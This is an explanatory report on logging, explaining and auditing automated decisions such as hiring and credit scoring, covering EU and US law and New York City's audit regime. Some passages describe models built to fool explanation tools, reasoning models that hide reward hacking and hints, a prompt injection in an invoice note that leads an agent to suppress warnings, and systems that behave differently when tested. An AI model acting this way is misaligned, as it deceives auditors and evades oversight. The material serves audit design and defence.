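Applicant 417's record contains her résumé, her test result and the reason for her rejection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the employer must not keep this data longer than it needs to, and she can often ask for it to be erased. Exceptions cover data that the employer needs for legal claims or must keep by law. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, though datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a baseline for retention schedules.

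Under a sensible retention schedule, the employer keeps the full record of a hiring decision until the time limit for claims has passed, and longer if the applicant complains. The employer then deletes the résumé and anything else that identifies the applicant, but keeps the model version, the settings and totals for each group. Nobody can then reconstruct the individual decision, but an auditor can still look for patterns across hiring rounds.

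Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the employer can store personal data separately and put only their hash in the log. It can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. Solozobov describes this approach for blockchain records. Hashing a score on its own would not keep it secret, since anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The employer should therefore combine the score with a long random number before hashing, and delete that number along with the data.

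Storage costs matter more for some systems than others. If each application takes 2 megabytes, the employer's 1,000 records fit on a cheap memory stick. A payment company that makes 10 million fraud checks a day and keeps 20 kilobytes on each would add 200 gigabytes daily. Solozobov suggests three tiers: basic details for every event, fuller records for a sample of those that cross a set threshold, and complete evidence for high-stakes decisions. Sampling is fine for monitoring a system, but a customer whose blocked payment wasn't in the sample can't challenge it. Every decision that seriously affects someone, including all 800 rejections, should therefore be in the top tier.

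A large log can still be quick to search. In the credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, every log entry includes the case number, so the work needed to reconstruct a case depends on the number of events in that case, not the size of the log.

Detailed records can also change how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who noticed a change described it as positive, but some had seen colleagues adjust the timing or content of records, or falsify them. For example, a recruiter who knows that the system records how long she spends on each file may leave files open when she isn't reading them.

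## Explaining an individual decision

The employer told applicant 417 that she had "less similar work experience than the applicants we invited". This reason is faithful to how the tool decided, but she can't tell from it that the tool counted five months of experience when she has more than five years. A useful explanation also gives enough detail for her to notice such a mistake.

### A phone contract in Vienna

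An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the main EU ruling on explanations, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the court found that CK could not understand from that explanation how the agency had reached her score.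 The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

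On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the system is. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had given her.

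A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with EU law.

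This division is sensible because the formula would probably not help CK, but an expert working for the authority may need it to check that the plain-language explanation is true. Its weakness is that the company has to hand over the information only when it claims secrecy. If the company sends a plausible but false explanation without claiming secrecy, the explanation may go unchecked.

Less than two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned credit agencies that a general description of their scoring would probably not be enough. Agencies have to explain the individual case, and the authority can fine those that don't. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling to a separate complaint, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. The credit agency had claimed trade secrecy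 without identifying the secrets or submitting them for review, and the court gave it four weeks to comply. That September the authority told another agency, KSV1870, and an energy supplier to explain why a customer could not get a contract, according to noyb (2025), the privacy group behind the complaint.

The right applies only if a decision took place. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling that had favoured a man whose credit score a mail-order company looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could automatically prevent a customer from paying by invoice or instalments, but it had not established whether this happened to the man. This makes the right hard to use for people who never learn of a decision, for example when an online shop doesn't show a customer the option of paying later.

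### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The right in the data protection regulation covers solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling include scores that someone else relies on heavily. It probably doesn't apply if a recruiter reads applicant 417's file and forms her own view, with the tool's score as one factor. The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under *Article 86*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

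The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems under point 2. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In a commentary, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc questions how much the article adds to data protection law but concludes that it can still be useful. The article's main value is probably in cases where a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

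The article doesn't specify how much detail is enough. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation should let people recognise a violation of their rights, and should therefore include the system's purpose and the specific data used. An employer could follow the article's wording quite closely and still leave the data out.

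The date from which Article 86 applies is also not entirely clear. The July 2026 amendment postponed many of the high-risk duties, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Cuatrecasas lists the first section of Chapter III among the postponed parts, and that section contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. Answering requests now would be safer than relying on that argument.

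### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* recounts that when Congress amended the Act in 1976, it wanted rejected applicants to learn, for example, that they had not lived in the area long enough. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

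The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The Bureau says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

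The interpretation also accepts two methods of choosing reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who barely qualified or all applicants. These methods can give different main reasons, as this invented example shows.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
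|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 5 | 24 | 14 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 6 |

The main reason is debt under the first method and the applicant's short credit history under the second. Both answers accurately reflect the score, but they compare her with different people. The first comparison seems more useful to her because it shows what separated her from people who got the loan.

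The CFPB's guidance on AI has changed more often than the rule itself. In 2023 it told lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless they were the real ones. In May 2025 it withdrew a set of guidance that included an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular in May 2026 again held lenders responsible for giving specific reasons, even when nobody can interpret the model. The regulation itself imposes this duty, so it does not depend on the circulars. The CFPB's 2026 amendment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, concerns disparate impact and other matters. The rule covers only credit, so it does not help a rejected job applicant.

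### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among several players. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants on a work-sample test (A) and years of similar work (B). The analyst scores one applicant four times, with both inputs, with A alone, with B alone and with neither, and replaces any input she leaves out with a fixed reference value.

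| Inputs used | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| A only | 35 |
| B only | 25 |
| Both | 50 |

A adds 15 points if it comes first (35 − 20) and 25 if it comes after B (50 − 25), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 20. B adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to 30, the difference between 20 and 50.

Of those 30 points, 10 appear only when both inputs are present. The method splits those 10 equally between the inputs, so someone who sees only the two totals can't tell that experience counts for more when the test result is good. The number of combinations to evaluate also doubles with each additional input. A tool with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

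The choice of reference value matters most. Both contributions here are positive, so they explain why the applicant, with 50 points, did better than a very weak application with 20, but not why she missed the cut-off of 64. If the analyst instead uses a typical applicant who narrowly got an interview as the reference, the values show where this applicant fell short, much as the first of the two US methods does.

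### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Applicant 417 scored 61, against a cut-off of 64. The analyst changes one entry at a time and rescores her application until the score passes 64:

| Entry | Recorded | Needed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar work | 5 months | 30 months | 65 |
| Work-sample test | 72 | 80 | 65 |

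To decide which change is smaller, the analyst must compare 25 months with 8 test points. One way is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ. If the standard deviation is 36 months for experience and 10 points for the test, the changes are 0.69 and 0.80 standard deviations, so the change in experience is smaller.

When the applicant reads that the tool recorded 5 months and that 30 would have been enough, she can immediately reply that she has 65, without needing to understand the model. The explanation doesn't guarantee that 30 months will be enough in the next round, because the top 200 will depend on who else applies. The explanation should leave out changes she can't make, such as being ten years younger. If a change in age would reverse the decision, the employer's lawyers should review it.

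A model simple enough to read needs neither Shapley values nor counterfactuals to explain its decisions. Suppose the tool gives half a point for each point on the test, 2 points for each full year of similar work and 20 for a valid licence, and invites everyone with at least 60. Applicant 417 gets 36 + 0 + 20 = 56. She can see that she needed two years of experience, and that the five full years she actually has would have given her 66. The calculation is the explanation, so the two can't differ. A Shapley value or a counterfactual describes a few effects of a model that remains hidden, so someone has to test whether the description is right.

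People need different explanations depending on what they have to do with them.

| Reader | Task | What to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Notice an error and decide whether to object | The data about her, the tool's role, and the smallest change that would have reversed the decision |
| Reviewer | Decide the case again | Each input's contribution, the original documents, and relevant facts the tool did not have |
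| External auditor | Check whether explanations are true across many cases | The model or its formula, past files, and the ability to rescore them |

Three sentences may be enough to explain the decision to applicant 417: "Our tool ranked you 214th of 1,000, and a recruiter approved the top 200 without opening your file. The tool recorded five months of similar work. With 30 months you would have been invited." Few employers would want to send the first sentence, but it describes how the decision was made.

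### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If an explanation names the right factor, changing that factor should change the score. The employer could take 200 rejected applications and set the factor named in each explanation to its typical value among invited applicants, then do the same with a factor the explanation did not name. If the first change lifts 150 applicants above the cut-off and the second lifts 20, the explanations contain real information about the model, but if the figures are 60 and 55, the explanations contain almost none. The replacements have to be realistic, because a model may behave strangely when it scores an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.

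The same weakness allows deliberate deception. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two popular attribution tools, which alter a person's record many times and measure how the score changes. Many of the altered records look unlike any real person's. The researchers built models that decided by race or sex alone when they classified a record as real, and by a harmless rule when they classified it as altered. The tools then often attributed the decisions to an irrelevant input. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

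Other researchers developed more realistic alterations, which are harder for a model to recognise, and ways to detect the switching. But in 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that counterfactuals are vulnerable too. They trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require equally large changes from two groups, but slightly altering the starting record produced counterfactuals that required much smaller changes from one group. An auditor should therefore not rely on explanations that the provider's own software generates. Comparing them with the real decisions in the log makes such manipulation much harder, because those decisions are where any discrimination against real applicants would occur.

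### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write a fluent reason for any score, but that reason may have little to do with how the model reached the score. Models that reason step by step before answering seem to offer a better explanation, since a reviewer can read the reasoning. Anthropic researchers tested how far to trust this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

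Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was usually longer than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't indicate faithfulness. In a second experiment, researchers trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit it in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

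Both models are well out of date, and rates for current ones may be higher or lower. An employer can measure its own model's rate the same way. It could add "recommended by a friend of the hiring manager" to 100 old applications and rescore them. If the added text changes 40 decisions and the model's explanations mention it for only 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%. The employer should then treat the explanations as suggestions about which factors to test, and base its letters to applicants on the results of rescoring.

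### Finding the step that changed the outcome

When several AI agents share a decision, an explanation may also have to identify the step that went wrong. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that the obvious method, rerunning each step to see whether the outcome changes, can lead investigators to blame a step that did nothing.

His example has four steps. In hiring terms, the first agent reformats the résumé, which has no effect on the score. The second searches a licence register and has a 50% chance of finding a licence, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The third writes a summary that nobody uses. The fourth follows the search result 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Half of the final score comes directly from the search and half from the fourth step. In the run under investigation, the search found a licence, the fourth step followed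 it, and the score was 100.

| Step | Average change if later steps run afresh | Average change if later steps keep their original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reformat résumé | −50 | 0 |
| 2. Search register | −50 | −50 |
| 3. Write summary | −5 | 0 |
| 4. Score applicant | −5 | −5 |

Rerunning the first step seems to matter as much as rerunning the search, because everything after it runs again, including the search. To avoid this, the analyst can reuse the random numbers from the original run, so that later steps change only if they respond to the step under test. The two irrelevant steps then have no effect. The analyst can also hold the fourth step's action fixed, which shows that 25 of the search's 50 points came directly from its result and 25 from its influence on the fourth step.

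However, a step can be harmful even if its measured effect is zero. In about one run in ten, the fourth step does the opposite of what the search found. Changing the search result then raises one half of the score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total effect is exactly zero even though the search matters. A step that always makes the same choice also shows no effect, because rerunning it changes nothing.

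Mahale also compared his method with an earlier rule that picks the last step with a clear effect. In 60 simulated runs, the earlier rule always picked the fourth step, while Mahale's method attributed the largest effect to the search in 52. The earlier rule finds where the outcome became settled. Mahale's method finds whose action made the difference, which is usually what an employer needs to know to correct the fault. The employer's report should state which of the two it identifies.

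These tests need the order of the steps, the software and hardware that the model ran on, and the key used to generate each random choice, in addition to what a good decision record already holds. Recording the key takes almost no extra work if the designer plans for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word does not guarantee the same answer each time. In an experiment that Mahale cites, 1,000 runs of one prompt with that setting gave 80 different answers. A replay must also not repeat actions with outside effects, such as sending a rejection email.

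EU law doesn't require any of this. Mahale points out that Article 86 doesn't require an explanation of how the system produced its output. Providers must already investigate the causes of serious incidents, but the logging duty, which might supply the evidence, does not apply yet. A draft European standard on logging, which was open for comment until August 2026, may specify what the logs must contain.

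The method has so far worked only on simulated examples with a known answer. Mahale planned a test on a live system but had no access to one, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real agents.

### Should serious decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model is an approximation, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or past convictions. Her team's three-rule model, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts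 there used.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) provides similar evidence from medicine. It compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The readable model did slightly better than a random forest, a standard opaque method (0.857 against 0.846 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The readable model also showed that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. An opaque model could have learned the same pattern and recommended sending asthma patients home, and its accuracy on past patients would still have looked excellent.

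The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the opposing argument in 2020 by asking whether a patient should be denied an opaque AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients when the human surgeon cures 80%. With a gap that large, insisting on readability would lead to more deaths. Opaque models do have a clear advantage with text, images and speech. Much of a job application is text, and a short list of rules cannot be used to interpret a cover letter.

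Readability also offers less protection than it seems to. Amsterdam's Smart Check was biased even though it belonged to the same family of readable models as the pneumonia model. In experiments with about 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that participants could more easily predict the output of a simple, visible model but were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, perhaps because the details distracted them.

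Rudin's argument is nonetheless strong for most decisions about credit, benefits and hiring, where the main inputs are facts that someone can list. Hinton's example depends on a large, measured advantage, which vendors rarely demonstrate. A reasonable rule would be to build a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it beats the readable model on real outcomes by enough to justify the loss of readability. If the hiring tool finds 71 good performers per 100 and a points system finds 70, the employer should use the points system. If the points system finds only 55, rejecting the hiring tool would harm capable applicants as well as the employer, who should keep the tool as long as its explanations pass the faithfulness tests.

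The employer can often get most of both advantages by using a language model to extract the dates, licences and types of work from each résumé, then scoring them with a points system that anyone can read. The model might still misread August 2026 as August 2021, but the applicant would see "similar work: 5 months, 0 points" and know what to dispute.

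## Opening the system to outside auditors

Applicant 417 can check the explanation of her own rejection because she knows how long she worked, but it takes an external audit to find out whether the tool misread other people's résumés or marks down everyone with a career gap.

Few laws require organisations to open their AI systems to outside auditors. The Canadian directive gives only federal departments the right to test proprietary systems. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of hiring tools will assess their tools' conformity themselves, without an outside body. New York City has required yearly outside audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and its experience is the best evidence of what can go wrong.

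### An audit in seven steps

For the hiring tool, a thorough audit would go like this:

1. Criteria: the auditor and the employer agree on what counts as a pass before anyone sees results. Nobody can test "the tool is fair", but an auditor can test "the tool reads at least 98% of employment dates correctly".
2. Scope: they name the version, the vacancies, the period and the parts of the process. An audit of version 4.2 doesn't cover version 4.3, and an audit of scores alone will miss a recruiter who never opens low-scoring files.
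3. Auditor: the employer, or preferably someone else, appoints a person who understands both statistics and hiring and has no stake in the result.
4. Access: a contract lists the systems, records and staff the auditor can reach. If the vendor refuses something, the refusal goes in the report.
5. Tests: the auditor draws a sample of past decisions, reruns them, compares outcomes between groups and submits paired applications.
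6. Report: the auditor gives a result for each criterion and lists what was missing. The employer can point out factual errors but can't edit the conclusions.
7. Publication: the regulator gets the full report and applicants get a readable summary. Earlier reports stay online, so that people can see whether the tool is improving.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor can query the system, inspect the model and its data, or read documents and interview staff. From each method, the auditor can learn things that the others can't reveal.

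| Question | Querying | Inspecting the model and data | Documents and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do identical applications from men and women get the same score? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does the tool misread dates? | Yes, using résumés with known dates | Yes, and often why | Only if staff have noticed |
| Did one employer supply faulty training data? | No | Yes | They may show where to look |
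| Does a secret phrase raise the score? | Only if the auditor guesses the phrase | Sometimes | Only if someone admits it |
| Why does the job require a degree? | No | No | Yes |
| Do recruiters open low-scoring files? | No | No | Yes, from activity records |

Querying is cheap and reveals little about the vendor's technology, but it often misses rare behaviour. If a faulty rule affects one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 2,000 realistic applications has only an 18% chance of triggering it.

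*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) recommends that future laws consider letting auditors run any test through a remote interface without seeing the model's parameters. This protects the vendor's design, but the auditor has to trust that the interface connects to the real model.

Documents and interviews can reveal faults that no test of the software would. An auditor who read the Robodebt files in 2015 would have found the legal advice against averaging incomes and the analysis showing that averaging usually gave the wrong debt. But staff tend to describe the official procedure in interviews. A manager may sincerely say that recruiters review every file even if they don't, so the auditor should compare the answer with the activity records.

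### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 (*Int. No. 1894-A*) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. Candidates who live in the city must also get at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications it assesses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

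New York City began enforcing its law on automated employment decision tools on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the details in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The required calculations don't cover age or disability. Under this law, an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, although discrimination law still applies.

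Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it. The tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use the same software in nearly the same way and have different duties. The fictional employer is covered if its recruiter accepts the top 200 as given, but if its written policy describes the score as one of four equal factors, the employer can argue that it isn't covered.

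### Few audits, and no way to tell who broke the law

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) had published a notice.

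The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where outsiders can't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

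Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, do not meet this guideline. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The law can give employers with bad results a financial reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relies on a published ratio could cost much more.

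### What the 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software often, but not always, screens people automatically, so the gap doesn't prove that 96% of the companies broke the law.

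Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers publish unfavourable figures. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The larger problem is that many of the figures are weak evidence about real hiring. Some demographic data was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for most applicants. The researchers calculated how low each ratio could be, much as the fictional employer's analyst did for the 150 people who didn't state their sex. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the others. The city doesn't let auditors fill such gaps by inferring people's sex or race, which prevents wrong inferences but leaves the range wide.

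When there is too little historical data on real applicants, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in another 9%. In one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so the tool's ratios would have looked good however biased it was.

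An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many customers of the same vendor, provided that it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. This pooling meant that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

For tools that produce scores, the law's measure is the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 255 of the fictional employer's 500 men (51%) and 175 of its 350 women (50%) score above the median, giving a ratio of 0.98. A more selective employer with the same scores interviews only the top 50 applicants, who include 35 of the men (7%) and 14 of the women (4%). Women advance at 0.57 times the men's rate at this second employer, but the published ratio is still 0.98.

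The record is also hard to follow over time. The researchers knew of no central collection kept by the city, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### Weak enforcement, and signs of change in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right agency.

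Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. The agency had received very few complaints, as one would expect if callers can't get through and applicants rarely know that a tool assessed them.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

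Enforcement may become stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division for data-driven investigations, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it adds no duties for private employers.

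### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

In New York, auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the vendor may choose and pay the auditor, and there is no list of approved auditors. An auditor who reports bad results can lose next year's contract. Since three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, losing one large vendor as a client might matter a lot to an auditor.

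Evidence from pollution control suggests that this incentive is strong. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how industrial plants got their environmental auditors. Normally a plant chose and paid its own. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the payment method may not explain the whole effect.

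A regulator could do the same for hiring tools by collecting a fee from vendors and assigning auditors for fixed terms. It would first need enough competent auditors to choose from.

An auditor's right to publish matters as much as the fee, because a vendor whose permission is required can block an honest auditor's findings. Two AI developers set out terms for outside assessors in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently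 within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are better than those of most commercial audits, and an employer could copy the ban on vetoes into its vendor contract. But the developers chose the assessors and negotiated the terms. A reader also can't judge whether a redaction was narrow without knowing what it removed. An auditor should therefore be able to say when a redaction affects the conclusions and to show a regulator the full text.

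The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses part of the independence problem. It sets requirements, including competence and impartiality, for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a vendor has suitable processes for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting faults. The certifier doesn't have to test each product's decisions, so a certificate is not evidence that a particular version of a hiring tool treats women fairly.

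### A proposal to grade independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that calling an auditor "independent" or "not independent" is too crude, especially now that companies use AI agents to audit other AI agents. They propose three grades from 0 to 3. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, such as its model, tools and hosting.

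| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the system | Evidence: where the records come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, prompts and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the organisation | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm the organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
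| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared learned component, and separate access to the data | Records with proof of which software produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a provider won't disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A named person has to sign the opinion, even if AI did most of the checking.

The main example is an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, which causes the agent to suppress a warning. The company's internal audit team then uses a second agent, built on the same model, to repeat the work from the provider's logs. The second agent is likely to obey the hidden instruction too. This audit scores 1 for party, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

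To estimate how little such an audit would find, the researchers assume that 90% of the first agent's misses have causes the two agents share, so the second agent would catch about ten of every 100 faults the first missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so only about six of those ten would come to light. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from tests of real agents.

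Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. If *n* auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In an earlier study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were only about as useful as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be as useful as 2.2 independent ones. It is therefore better to pay for one check that works differently, such as fixed rules for matching invoices, than for more agents.

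The rule that sets the overall grade to the lowest of the three grades is less convincing, because it treats a 2 on one scale as equal to a 2 on another. An outside firm that uses the audited company's own model gets an overall grade of 0, as does a system that reports on itself. Yet in the researchers' calculations, the outside firm would expose 90% of cases in which an operator altered the log, while self-reporting would expose none. Readers should look at all three grades, which the proposal requires auditors to publish.

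The grades also don't show whether the evidence is complete. A signed log of only the first page of every résumé would be authentic but could hide errors on the second page. The researchers therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a tool that only scores applications for a human to decide on. A typical New York audit would probably score 2 for party, because the vendor or employer pays an outside firm, and 1 for evidence, because the data come from logs the vendor controls. For high-risk uses, they provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale, so the evidence score would be too low.

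### Passing an audit without deserving to

A vendor can give its auditor only favourable data, such as 3,000 cases from the five customers with the best results. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample from the complete log and compare the number of entries with the employers' counts of applicants. If an outsider holds the log's nightly codes, the vendor can't later remove cases unnoticed. But these checks can't recover cases that nobody logged, and they don't supply missing demographic data.

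The system may also behave differently when someone tests it. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A hiring vendor could give the auditor a special version of its system, or the model might treat artificial-looking résumés more carefully.

The auditor can respond by rerunning real past decisions and by adding test applications to the live queue without the vendor's knowledge. The test applications work only if they look genuine. The employer has to know about them so it can remove them before they take interview places from real applicants.

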